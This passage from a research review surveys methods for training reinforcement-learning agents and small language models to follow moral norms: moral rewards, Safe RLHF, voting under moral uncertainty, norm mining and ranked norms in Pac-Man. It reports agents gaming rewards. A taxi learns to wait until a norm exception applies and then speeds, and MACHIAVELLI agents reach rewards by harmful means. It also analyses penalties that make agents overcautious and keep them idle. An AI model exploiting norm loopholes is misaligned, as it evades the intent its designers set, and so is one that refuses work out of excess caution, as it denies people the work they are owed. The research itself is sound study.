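Suppose three agents have 8, 3 and 1 units of well-being and the richest gains another unit. The total rises from 12 to 13, the worst-off agent still has 1, and the sum of the agents' distances from the average rises from 8 to about 9.3. If the signals for these three changes are 1, 0 and −1, they cancel and the agent receives only its own reward. If the richest instead gives up one unit so that the poorest gains two, all three signals are positive. The method records only the direction of a change, so a slight loss and a disastrous one produce the same negative signal under a given principle.

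Woodgate and Ajmeri tested this in a grid world where each agent can gather berries of only one colour and some colours are more plentiful. Agents can eat berries or throw them to others. An episode ends when all agents have died or 200 steps have passed.

| Society | Inequality (Gini index) | Berries of the worst-off agent | Total berries | Episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
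| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| Combined | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

The combined society came first or second on all four measures. It also achieved each principle's aim better than agents using only that principle, although the difference in inequality was only 0.01. Maximin agents gathered more berries in total than utilitarian ones, and egalitarian agents did more for the worst-off than maximin agents did. Apparently, a reward named after a principle isn't always the best way to achieve that principle's aim. Woodgate and Ajmeri call the results preliminary, and they give only averages, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

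### Virtue as a habit

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object to compressing several moral considerations into one number, because this hides the trade-offs and encourages agents to game the number. They prefer to treat a virtue as a disposition of the policy that should persist when partners or incentives change, and suggest testing for it by swapping the agent's partner or reversing its incentives after training.

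One method they discuss, affinity-based reinforcement learning, gives the agent a model policy to stay close to. It maximises

E[R] − λL

where L is the mean squared difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of the model policy. In the parcel game, suppose the model policy cooperates with probability 0.9 and the agent cooperates with probability p. Cooperating lowers the payoff by 1 whatever the other robot does, so in a single round the best p is 0.9 − 1/(2λ). At λ = 1 the agent cooperates 40% of the time, and at λ = 5 it does so 80% of the time.

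The agent keeps this habit when its partner changes, because p is the same against a cooperator and a defector. But if all payoffs double, the agent with λ = 5 cooperates 70% of the time instead of 80%, and if they grow tenfold it stops cooperating. The designer must therefore choose λ and a model policy instead of a penalty. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that both are hard to choose in complex tasks, and they ask whether standard reinforcement learning can avoid reducing ethics to a single number.

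### Fine-tuning a language model on moral rewards

A language model that acts as an agent reads a description of its situation and replies with an action. Developers commonly shape such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which one they prefer. This leaves the values behind the comparisons implicit. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) instead uses the utilitarian and norm-based formulas directly as rewards.

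They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about two billion parameters. Each prompt included the same payoffs as in the population study and both players' last moves. They labeled the actions "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma or cooperation, to prevent the model from repeating what it had read about the game. They updated the model with PPO after each batch of answers. The norm penalty was 3, and the penalty for any answer other than the two permitted actions was 6.

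The opponent played tit-for-tat, which means that it copied the model's previous move. Over 1,000 training episodes, the model learned the following:

| Reward | Behaviour against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Game payoffs | Defects |
| Norm-based | Almost never defects against a cooperator, and mostly cooperates |
| Utilitarian | Cooperates |
| Game payoffs with norm penalty | Cooperates about half the time, but avoids defecting against a cooperator |

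With the combined reward, cooperating is better by 2 after the opponent has cooperated, because the penalty for defecting is 3 and the gain from it is only 1. After the opponent has defected, defecting is better by 1. The model's behaviour fits both calculations.

The selfish model's behaviour is odd, because a player that looked ahead would cooperate with tit-for-tat. Steady cooperation brings a payoff of 3 per round, while steady defection soon brings only 1. The model probably learned from the immediate payoff of each answer, in which case the experiment shows that a model can learn a moral rule for a single move but does not test long-term strategy.

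Tennant and colleagues also trained a model on the game payoffs for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. The second phase undid much of the model's selfish strategy, and in later tests it played much like models trained only on the moral reward. The results were similar when two models trained against each other, though the utilitarian and combined rewards led to somewhat more defection.

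### Whether the training carried over

The researchers then tested the models on four other games with two new action names, against an opponent that moved at random. They measured moral regret, the difference between the highest moral reward a player could have earned and the reward it earned.

Models trained on the norm had very little regret, measured against that norm, in every game. Always cooperating would also have kept regret low, but these models mostly defected after the opponent defected, so they had learned to respond to the opponent's last move. This is good evidence that the conditional rule carried over.

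The utilitarian models cooperated in nearly every situation, whatever the payoffs. This maximised the total payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in a game where doing so required defection. The models had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total. Training on a single game cannot distinguish these two goals, because both require the same actions there.

A further test suggests the models had partly learned to associate values with particular words. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models' behaviour changed and they could not apply what they had learned to the reversed labels. The models also tended to repeat their trained pattern in response to unrelated prompts that used the same action names without payoffs, especially if the prompt mentioned a game or another agent's previous move. Outside the game, choosing "action1"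 out of habit has no moral value. The training prompts also asked which action would earn the most points, so a model rewarded for cooperating was learning to answer against its instructions.

Even without moral training, language models respond to the structure of a game. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) found that every model tested cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in a public goods game, where players pay into a common pot. This may be because players can contribute part of their money to the pot, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma they must either cooperate fully or defect.

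The two moral rewards also differ in how easily a designer can use them outside a game. Tennant and colleagues point out that the utilitarian reward requires knowing or reliably estimating what the other player earned, while the norm requires only remembering that player's last move. In most real tasks, the agent isn't given other people's payoffs.

### Moral choices in text games

Text adventures offer more varied situations than a table of payoffs. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated 25 of them, including *Zork*. For each morally significant event, the annotations record whether it is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is. The games often award points for theft or violence, or at least don't penalize it.

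The researchers gave their agent an "artificial conscience", a language model trained to recognise immoral acts. When this model classified an action as immoral with high confidence, the program subtracted a fixed amount from the action's Q-value. A large enough subtraction works much like an action filter, except that the agent can still choose an immoral action if every alternative has a lower Q-value. The conscience reduced immoral behaviour without reducing progress in the games. But the agents of that time completed only a small part of most games, so the experiment could not show how a conscience would affect a skilled agent.

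*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which uses 134 interactive stories with more than half a million scenes. A language model labelled the scenes for ethical violations, harm to people's well-being and the pursuit of power. Agents trained to collect rewards often did so by harmful means. The researchers tried to restrain these agents by adding an artificial conscience, and they instructed language-model agents to behave morally. Both methods reduced harm but generally lowered the reward too.

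*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) applies the correction after training. The agent first learns to maximise its reward. Then, as it plays, classifiers evaluate the available actions and shift its choices. The designer can adjust the strength of this shift, or target a particular kind of violation, without retraining the agent. This makes the trade-off between reward and harm easier to control but does not remove it.

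### Separating harm from helpfulness

Ordinary preference training has the same trade-off. If people give one overall verdict on two answers, a very helpful but somewhat harmful answer can win, and the resulting reward doesn't show how much harm the extra help was worth.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asks people to judge separately which answer is more helpful and which is more harmful. One model learns a reward from the helpfulness judgments, and another learns a cost from the harm judgments. People also mark each answer as safe or unsafe, so that a positive cost means the answer is unsafe. Training then uses the Lagrangian method to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit.

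Like a limit on average violations, this limit lets safe answers offset dangerous ones. If one answer has a cost of 9 and nine others have a cost of −1 each, the average is 0 and the model meets a limit of 0. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) addresses this by applying the limit to each prompt and counting only the costs above it. The nine safe answers then count as 0 and the average becomes 0.9, so the model has to make the dangerous answer safer to meet the limit.

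The average cost on a sample of prompts may also be lower than the true average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) therefore adds a margin for statistical error during training, then tests at a chosen confidence level whether the trained language model meets the cost limit. The guarantee covers harm as the cost model measures it, so it depends on the quality of the judgements used to train the cost model.

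## Norms that are disputed, uncertain or learned

All the methods described so far need somebody to supply the norm, whether as a formula, a moral reward or a set of judgements about harm. But people disagree about what is right, and they follow many norms that nobody has written down. In these cases, a designer has to combine rival views or work out the norm from what people do.

### When moral theories disagree

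In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) train agents to act when it is uncertain which moral theory is correct. Each theory has a credence, the probability that it is right. The credences add up to 1 and may come from the designer's beliefs or from a survey. Each theory also has a choice-worthiness function, which scores an action and its immediate outcome in a given state. This function replaces the reward function, so an agent with two theories has two rewards to reconcile.

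The test problems are trolley dilemmas on a small grid. In the simplest, the agent can use a switch to divert the trolley from X people to one bystander. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. The deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, counts only harm the agent causes.

| Theory | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −X |
| Deontological | −1 | 0 |

The obvious approach is to multiply each theory's score by the agent's credence in that theory and add the results. Suppose X is 5 and the agent has 40% credence in the utilitarian theory and 60% in the deontological one. Switching then scores −0.4 − 0.6 = −1 and doing nothing scores 0.4 × (−5) = −2, so the agent switches.

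If the designer had written −10 instead of −1 for the deontological objection to switching, the theory would still rank the two actions in the same order, since multiplying all its scores by ten does not change its preferences. But switching would now score −0.4 − 6 = −6.4, and the agent would do nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that neither scale is more correct, because the two theories measure different things. They recommend adding scores only for theories that share a scale.

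Ethical embedding can calculate a weight because the designer has already defined which policies are ethical. Here that definition is disputed, so this kind of calculation cannot determine the weights.

### Letting the theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the scale of its scores, and they test two voting schemes based on this principle.

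In Nash voting, each theory becomes a separate learner with the same budget of votes for the episode. At every step, the learners cast votes for or against each action, the program multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The learners train against each other in search of a Nash equilibrium. In the simple trolley problem, there is no later decision to save votes for, so each learner casts all its votes and the theory with the higher credence wins, however many people are on the track. When a second trolley follows, with an unknown number of people on the track, the learners save some votes if the first decision matters little.

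Variance voting removes the strategy by calculating the votes from each theory's Q-values. For each theory, the program computes the variance of these values across the available actions, averages it over the situations the agent meets, and divides the values by the resulting standard deviation. It then weights the results by credence and adds them. Multiplying a theory's scores by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten, so the change cancels out.

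For example, the trolley problem can be treated as a single choice in which X is anything from 1 to 10, the range used in training. The deontological scores of −1 and 0 have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the utilitarian scores have one of about 2.6 when averaged in this way. When X is 5, dividing the difference between the two actions by the standard deviation gives 4/2.6, or about 1.54, for the utilitarian theory and 1/0.5 = 2 for the deontological one. With credences of 40% in the utilitarian theory and 60% in the deontological one, the weighted case for switching is 0.62 and the case against is 1.2, so the agent does nothing.

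The same arithmetic gives the credence in utilitarianism above which the agent switches:

| Method | X = 2 | X = 5 | X = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, with −1 for causing harm | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Adding, with −10 for causing harm | 91% | 71% | 53% |
| Nash voting | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Variance voting | 84% | 57% | 37% |

### What the voting schemes cost

Nash voting cannot choose a compromise that no theory ranks first. In another version of the dilemma, the agent can push a man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing. The last column gives the variance-voting score for equal credences and X = 5, calculated as before.

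| Action | Utilitarian | Deontological | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −1.40 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 | −0.73 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 | −1.09 |

Variance voting selects diverting the trolley, which is not the first choice under either theory but is tolerable under both. In the experiments, Nash voting selected only pushing the man or doing nothing, apart from minor errors.

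Variance voting has a different weakness. Adding an option that no theory favours can change the outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simple dilemma, with a score of −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. This widens the range of utilitarian scores so much that the difference between one death and five becomes tiny by comparison. For X = 5, the credence needed for switching rises from 57% to about 89%. A designer could delete the doomsday action, unless a third theory with a small credence favoured it.

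The choice of training situations has a similar effect. If X ranged from 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 10, the agent would need a credence of about 93% in utilitarianism to save five people. Variance voting therefore removes the arbitrary scale of the scores but makes the decision depend on which other dilemmas the designer included.

Some such flaw is unavoidable. Arrow's theorem, a result about elections, shows that a voting system that doesn't use chance cannot have all three of these properties: no single voter always decides, an option that every voter likes less than another never wins, and adding an option does not make a previous loser win. If the agent instead picks a theory at random at each step, in proportion to its credence in each, it will eventually act on a theory with a credence of 0.1%, even if that theory recommends a catastrophe.

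Learning by trial and error creates a further problem, which moral philosophers rarely consider because they usually discuss single choices. Suppose a guard protects the man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. Ordinary Q-learning calculates each theory's Q-values as if the agent will next take the action that theory rates best, so the utilitarian Q-value for lying includes the benefit of pushing. If the deontological theory wins the next vote, the agent will have lied without saving anyone, which is worse than doing nothing under the deontological theory and no better under the utilitarian one. Ecoffet and Lehman solve this with SARSA, which updates each theory's values using the action the agent actually takes next.

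Their agents also take the credences as an input, so a designer can revise the credences after training. The experiments are only illustrations, however. The researchers trained each variant once, and where training was unstable, they chose the result they judged closest to the equilibrium.

### Learning a norm from demonstrations

An agent can learn from examples if people find good behaviour easier to show than to describe. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues gave an agent two policies and a way to switch between them.

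The first policy comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on the task reward. The second comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations. The designer lists features of behaviour, such as the number of steps and the number of garden squares crossed. The algorithm looks for feature weights for which the best policy has about the same feature totals as the demonstrations.

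Suppose human couriers always take the street instead of the shorter route, which crosses two garden squares. Any penalty above 2 per square would explain their choice, so the demonstrations fit a penalty of 3 as well as one of 300, even though the two would lead to different behaviour during roadworks. The algorithm that Noothigattu and colleagues describe returns several sets of weights, and the designer picks one by inspecting the policies they produce.

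A contextual bandit, a learner that repeatedly chooses among a few options based on the current situation, then selects which policy controls the agent at each step. It estimates how well each policy performs in different contexts and tracks how uncertain each estimate is. To choose, it draws a plausible value for each policy given that uncertainty, follows the policy with the higher value and updates its estimate. It aims to maximize a weighted average of the task reward and the learned moral reward, so somebody still has to choose the weights.

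Noothigattu and colleagues do not have the agent follow the moral policy all the time, because demonstrators may show what to avoid without showing how to do the job well, and may not have covered every situation. Switching between policies also makes the agent easier to inspect, because an observer can see which policy is in control. In tests on Pac-Man, they report, the agent could pursue its reward, keep to the demonstrated constraints, or mix the two.

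*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) learns rewards from demonstrations, which may come from several demonstrators with different norms. People then pick the behaviour they prefer from each pair they are shown, and the method uses their choices to narrow down the weights for combining the rewards.

For the delivery robot, the designer could ask people whether it should cross two garden squares or take a detour of 20 steps. Crossing the garden returns 7 − 2x, where x is the penalty per square, and the detour returns 10 − 20 = −10. Preferring the detour therefore implies a penalty above 8.5, which the designer could not infer from the couriers' trips. But a comparison can determine the weights only if people agree on the answer.

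Later methods do the work of both systems in different ways. Neufeld's norm-guided agents weigh the task against the norms for each action, instead of switching between policies. Safe RLHF also relies on people's comparisons, but sets the weight on harm automatically instead of asking people for it.

### Finding norms and their exceptions in data

Alcaraz's 2026 thesis on Pinocchio describes a full pipeline for agents whose norms come from several parties, such as a taxi company and the police. The pipeline starts with a list of norms. A designer who doesn't have one can use norm mining, which extracts norms from records of behaviour or from text. Alcaraz reviews about 15 years of such methods and leaves the choice of method to the designer.

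Some methods treat a behaviour as a norm once its frequency among agents passes a threshold. Others look for events that precede a sanction, or search laws and contracts for words such as "must". One Bayesian method compares how well the observed behaviour fits a candidate norm with how well it fits the absence of any norm.

Norm synthesis creates new rules instead of finding existing ones. IRON, a system by Morales and colleagues, does this while the agents are running. If delivery robots kept colliding at a corner, such a system might add a rule that robots give way to traffic from the left. IRON is designed to keep only rules that are effective and necessary, and it merges specific rules into general ones when it has enough evidence. Synthesis can be hard to compute. Finding a single conditional norm with a deadline that correctly sorts a set of recorded behaviours into good and bad is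 NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

Once the norms are known, the pipeline uses an algorithm called ARIA to look for their exceptions. ARIA takes records of situations, each labelled with whether the decision of interest was taken. It represents every fact, such as "street blocked", as an argument that can attack other arguments. It starts with a graph containing only the decision and adds one attack at a time. It ranks graphs by how few wrong predictions they make, then by how few attacks they contain.

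On six standard datasets, ARIA averaged 91.5% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for a support vector machine, a common type of classifier. Without one of the six, a set of heart disease records, ARIA would be about two points behind. But ARIA produces a graph that a person can read. The six datasets cover subjects such as wine, flowers and votes in Congress, and none concerns norms. ARIA also reached 98.4% on a seventh, a small set of choices from the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a driverless car should spare.

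### Arguing about whether a norm applies

Each stakeholder in the pipeline has an avatar, a set of rules that turns facts into arguments and specifies which arguments attack which. After each action, the pipeline uses these arguments to determine whether a given norm was in force, not to decide what the agent should do.

The ban on stopping on the road is one example. The taxi company's avatar argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the ban. The police avatar argues that there is a free parking space nearby, which attacks the exception for taxis. The program accepts every unattacked argument, rejects the arguments they attack, and repeats the process with what is left. It therefore accepts the argument about the parking space, rejects the exception, and accepts the ban. A taxi that has stopped on the road in this situation receives a violation signal of −1.

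When two arguments attack each other, the procedure can't decide between them, so the program applies a ranking of the stakeholders. If the ranking doesn't resolve the conflict, the program treats the norm as not in force, which favours the agent.

Alcaraz prefers this to a majority vote because a stakeholder with a good argument can change the result for everyone. But the procedure does not measure how strong an argument is. The company can suspend a norm by supplying one exception that the other avatars cannot answer, so every party has a reason to write as many exceptions as it can.

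### Training the taxi

The agent then learns by Neufeld's norm-guided method, which gives the norms strict priority. After training, the designer can remove the avatars so that the taxi doesn't have to contain the company's private rules. Investigators could reconnect the avatars after an accident to find out which norms had applied.

Alcaraz also tests a less strict version with a tolerance δ, which keeps every action whose expected violations are within δ of the lowest. Suppose one action has no expected violations and a task value of 10, a second has 0.2 expected violations and a task value of 15, and a third has 1 expected violation and a task value of 20. The strict agent takes the first action, while an agent with δ = 0.3 keeps the first two and takes the second because its task value is higher.

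The tests used a taxi on a 10-by-10 grid with bans on driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. In the basic version, the trained taxi earned 77 out of a possible 79 points without any violations. When the map offered a shortcut across the pavement, an agent with a tolerance of one violation took it to earn more. The taxi also learned to obey a human operator who sometimes reimposed the speed limit when an exception would have lifted it.

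In another version, the avatar for one stakeholder, the company, lifted the speed limit for a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening, on the ground that it was late. Waiting without a passenger did not lower the reward, so the taxi learned to wait until evening and then speed. It earned the highest possible score, 140.5, with no recorded violations. The taxi had learned norm avoidance, as in the example of the robot with the bin, without anyone intending it.

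The results show that an agent can learn from the verdicts of such a debate. The whole pipeline was not tested, because Alcaraz wrote the taxi's norms and arguments by hand and evaluated ARIA separately. The taxi experiments also compare only two versions of his own agent.

### What people do and what they ought to do

The main objection to learning norms from behaviour is that what people do may differ from what they ought to do. Alcaraz raises it against a proposal by Scheutz and Little to derive obligations from observed behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning. People who take something from a shop nearly always pay, and people going to the tenth floor nearly always take the lift. Paying is an obligation and taking the lift is a convenience, but they look alike in the data. The data may also include people who break the rules.

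One answer is to study what people punish instead of what they do. Nobody disapproves of a person who takes the stairs, for example. The berry-planting agents did this when they learned from a public record of sanctions. However, when everyone obeys a norm, there are no sanctions to observe, and Alcaraz notes that this makes prohibitions hard to detect. Groups also punish people for breaking bad norms, as the agents that settled on blue berries did.

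Another answer is to use sources that state what people ought to do, such as laws and contracts. This avoids confusing duty with habit, but it misses unwritten norms, which are the main reason for learning from behaviour.

The Pinocchio pipeline limits the problem by requiring the norm in advance and learning only its exceptions, but the objection still applies to those exceptions. If most couriers cross the garden when it rains, ARIA will learn that rain suspends the ban, although the owner may regard rain as just a common excuse. In one Moral Machine scenario, ARIA's graph justifies sparing two people who are crossing legally over five who are not. The graph explains a pattern in people's choices but doesn't show that those choices were right.

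Asking people to judge behaviour, as MORAL does, comes closer to identifying what is right, since a person can prefer a robot that behaves better than most couriers. But what people prefer may still not be right. The credences in Ecoffet and Lehman's method have the same problem if they come from a survey. A survey can show that 40% of people accept a theory, but the agent needs the probability that the theory is right.

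## What compliance costs in task performance

The delivery robot gets a return of 7 for crossing the garden and 3 for taking the street, so a ban on crossing lowers its return by at least 4. No penalty, limit or filter can recover that loss, because the norm forbids the act with the higher return. If a robot obeys the ban but gets only 1, it has lost another 2, perhaps because it learned a roundabout route. Better training could recover those 2.

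Researchers usually report only the total loss. In the MACHIAVELLI stories, for example, moral restraint generally lowered the agents' reward, but that alone does not show whether the stories paid for harm or the restraint was clumsy. Separating the two causes takes four numbers. Let G\* be the best return anyone could achieve without the norm and N\* the best return with it. Let G and N be the returns that the trained agents actually achieve. Then

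G − N = (G\* − N\*) + (N\* − N) − (G\* − G)

The first bracket is the unavoidable cost and the second the avoidable cost. The third is how far the agent without norms falls short of its own best. For the robot that earns 1, the equation is 7 − 1 = 4 + 2 − 0. If the robot without norms had never discovered the garden route, it would earn 3, the same as a compliant robot on the street, and the compliant robot would seem to lose nothing.

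The avoidable costs of compliance can be far larger than the unavoidable ones. In Neufeld's miniature Pac-Man tests, adding a filter that enforced the norms to an already trained agent cut its average score from 442 to 25. An agent that trained with the norms and then played with the same filter scored 448, so nearly all of the first agent's loss was avoidable.

### Penalties that are too large

A penalty that is too small lets the robot trespass. To see what happens when it is too large, suppose that the street is no longer quite safe. Once in 100 trips, a gust of wind pushes the robot onto the grass, which counts as a violation but does not delay the parcel. The robot can also stay at home, for a return of 0. With a penalty of x per violation, the three options are worth:

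- garden: 7 − x
- street: 3 − 0.01x
- home: 0

If the penalty is x, the street is better than the garden when 0.99x > 4, so the penalty has to be more than about 4.04. The street is better than staying at home when 0.01x < 3, so the penalty has to be less than 300. Above 300, the robot never leaves home. Between these limits, it delivers parcels and almost never trespasses.

The upper limit on the penalty is the street's return divided by the probability of an accident. If the wind blew the robot onto the grass once in ten trips, the limit would fall to 30. Several norms together can make an agent overcautious even if none would alone. With ten norms, a 1% risk of breaking each and a penalty of 50 for each, the street would be worth 3 − 10 × 0.01 × 50 = −2, and the robot would stay at home.

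When the street is unsafe, the unavoidable loss in return depends on how many violations the designer accepts. Going from one violation per trip to one in 100 trips lowers the return by 4. Preventing that remaining violation lowers it by another 3, or 300 per violation prevented. If the designer accepts none, the total loss is 7, and better training cannot reduce it.

### Why strict priority keeps the robot at home

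Staying at home has 0 expected violations and taking the street has 0.01, so a robot that gives the norm strict priority stays at home. It would still stay at home if the wind caught it only once in a million trips, whereas a penalty would then have to exceed 3 million to keep it there. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states the underlying assumption that a strict order ranks an infinitesimal gain on the first objective above a large gain on the second.

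Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested these agents in Pac-Man. They won most of their games in a simplified version while complying with the norms, but performed worse in a more complex version.

The theorems about ranked norms do not rule out this outcome. In Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), Ciabattoni and Neufeld describe their ordered restraining bolt, which calculates penalties from a ranking of norms. They write that an agent that learns optimal behaviour will violate norms "as little as possible", a description that also fits a robot that stays at home.

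A designer could make delivery an obligation too and rank it above the ban. The robot would then have to leave home, and if both routes always led to a delivery, the ban would make it take the street. But if deliveries by the street failed once in 1,000 trips and deliveries through the garden never failed, the robot would cross the garden every time, because the same extreme caution would now apply to missed deliveries.

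### Allowing some tolerance

Alcaraz proposed his tolerance margin because critics might find strict priority too strict. With a margin anywhere from 0.01 to just under 1 expected violation, the robot rules out the garden, keeps the street and home as options, and takes the street. The margin also protects against estimation errors from unfinished learning. If two equally good actions have estimates of 0.999 and 0.998, strict priority discards the second.

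Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst actions. For the robot that difference is 1, so a margin of 10% allows 0.1 expected violations and the robot takes the street. But adding a route through a flower show that would break the norm 20 times raises the margin to 2, which makes the garden acceptable. The designer has to make sure that a very bad option doesn't widen the margin enough to permit a less bad one.

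Fixed thresholds can also rule out a sensible policy. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a maze with several rows of bad tiles, some worse than others. Going around any row takes two extra steps. The natural policy is to go around the worst tiles and walk over the mild ones, but neither of the paper's two threshold types can produce it. One reason is discounting, which makes the goal worth less from far away. A threshold low enough to allow a detour at the start therefore also allows detours near the goal, and the agent avoids the mild tiles too.

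### Six sets of norms in Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues presented a larger test of these ideas at a knowledge representation conference in July 2026. They adapted the normative restraining bolt to neural networks and gave up strict priority, partly because a self-driving car that followed it would never drive anywhere.

Their Pac-Man maze has 55 food pellets worth 10 points each, two ghosts and two power pellets. Winning brings 500 points, losing costs 500, and each step costs 1. Each power pellet lets Pac-Man eat both ghosts for 200 points apiece, so he can eat four in a game. A perfect game is worth 550 + 500 + 800 − 55 = 1,795 points. The researchers tested six sets of norms:

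| Set | Norms |
|---|---|
| Vegan | Do not eat ghosts |
| Vegetarian | Do not eat ghosts, except the blue one |
| Hungry | Eat a ghost before the score reaches 100 |
| HungryVegan | The ban and the duty to eat together |
| HungryVegetarian | The ban, the exception and the duty to eat |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | The ban, the duty to eat, and a duty to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost |

HungryVegan's norms conflict, because Pac-Man cannot reach 100 points without breaking one of them. The duty to eat ranks higher, so he should eat exactly one ghost. In HungryVegetarian, he can satisfy every norm by eating the blue ghost early.

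### Searching for the penalties

The exact calculation of penalties is out of the question in a maze this large, so Neufeld and colleagues searched for them. For each set of norms, a program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. It trained five policies with each combination, tested each policy in 1,000 games, and rated the results with this formula:

ζ = (average score / highest possible score) + Σ b^w(i) × fᵢ

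Here fᵢ is the share of possible violations of norm i that the agent avoided, and w(i) is the norm's rank, with larger numbers for more important norms. Two norms can share a rank. The number b, at least 1, sets how strict the ranking is. At b = 10, avoiding all violations of the lower-ranked norm counts for 10 times as much as a perfect score, and avoiding all violations of the higher-ranked norm counts for 100 times as much. A large enough b gives the same result as strict priority.

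The formula also applies to the delivery robot. The highest return is 7 and each trip has at most one violation, so the garden scores 1, the street 3/7 + 0.99b, and home b. At b = 10, the street scores highest, with 10.33 against 10 for home. Once b exceeds about 43, home scores highest.

The formula is still a weighted sum. For the robot, b = 10 ranks the routes exactly as a penalty of 70 would. The designer therefore still has to choose b by deciding how much task performance to give up to avoid a violation. The search then finds penalties that make an imperfect learner behave as the formula requires.

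With only the ban in force, heavier penalties reduced both the violations and the score until both levelled off. The search selected a penalty of 1,637, although a ghost is worth only 200. As with the robot, a wide range of penalties gave similar behaviour. The conflict in HungryVegan narrowed this range, because too heavy a penalty for eating ghosts made the agent neglect its duty to eat one.

As a check, Neufeld and colleagues also ran the search on the small merchant game. It found different penalties from those found by the exact method, which looks for the smallest penalties that work, but both sets led to the same policy.

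Neufeld and colleagues tested b by re-rating the policies trained for HungryVegetarian with different values of it. As b rose, the top-rated policies neglected the duty to eat slightly less often but broke the ban much more often. Their scores also rose because they ate more ghosts. The researchers conclude that a weaker ranking gives better behaviour overall. That is plausible in Pac-Man, but if the higher-ranked norm protected lives, a designer might accept many minor violations to prevent one more death.

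### How much the ban itself removes

For the final test, the researchers trained 20 new policies for each setting and ran each policy for 10,000 games. They used both learning algorithms, DQN and PPO. The table gives averages per game. For agents without norms, the violation figures cover behavior that would have broken the norms.

| Norms | Algorithm | Violations of the ban | Violations of the duty to eat | Games won | Score |
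|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry | DQN | – | 0.12 | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | – | 0.06 | 83% | 1,441 |
| HungryVegan | DQN | 0.09 | 0.41 | 18% | 44 |
| HungryVegan | PPO | 1.03 | 0.04 | 82% | 909 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | DQN | 0.86 | 0.12 | 77% | 856 |
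| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO | 1.10 | 0.03 | 90% | 1,030 |

With DQN, the ban cut the number of ghosts eaten from 3.71 per game to 0.009 and the score from 1,490 to 869. The ghosts that Pac-Man no longer ate were worth 740 points, but his score fell by only 621, so he scored about 119 points more from everything else. Most of that gain came from winning more games, since turning a loss into a win is worth 1,000 points. Perhaps chasing ghosts had often left him next to one when it stopped being scared. The pattern was the same with PPO, where he gave up 728 points' worth of ghosts and his score fell by 660.

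The perfect scores allow a rough split of the cost. A perfect game is worth 1,795 points, or 995 without the 800 points from ghosts. The DQN agent fell short of perfection by 305 points without the ban and by 126 with it, so its score was 800 + 126 − 305 = 621 points lower under the ban. Ghosts move at random, which makes perfect scores unrealistic, so these figures are only upper limits. Still, they suggest that the ban accounts for the whole drop and that training under it did no harm.

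The Vegetarian results show a loss of points that was clearly avoidable. Both algorithms rarely ate the forbidden orange ghost, but PPO scored 251 points less than DQN. The DQN agent ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, about as many as without norms, while the PPO agent ate only 0.73. That difference of 1.17 ghosts is worth 234 points, which accounts for nearly the whole gap. PPO had learned to avoid blue ghosts even though the norms allowed eating them, probably because its input made the two ghosts hard to tell apart.

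### When the norms conflict

In HungryVegan, the PPO agent came close to the ideal. It ate about one ghost per game, missed the deadline in 4% of games, and won 82%. The DQN agent won 18% of its games and averaged 44 points.

The DQN agent ate a ghost in about 9% of its games and violated the duty to eat in 41%. Both happened in fewer than 1% of games, so the agent broke neither norm in about half of its games. In those games, Pac-Man's score must have stayed below 100, the deadline for the duty to eat, either because a ghost caught him early or because he kept away from the food. A table that listed only violations would show those games as complete successes.

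The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN, because the researchers searched for the penalties using PPO and then gave DQN the same ones. A search with DQN might have found penalties that suited it better. But DQN had also done much worse in preliminary runs with penalties set by hand, so the penalties are probably not the only reason it did worse here.

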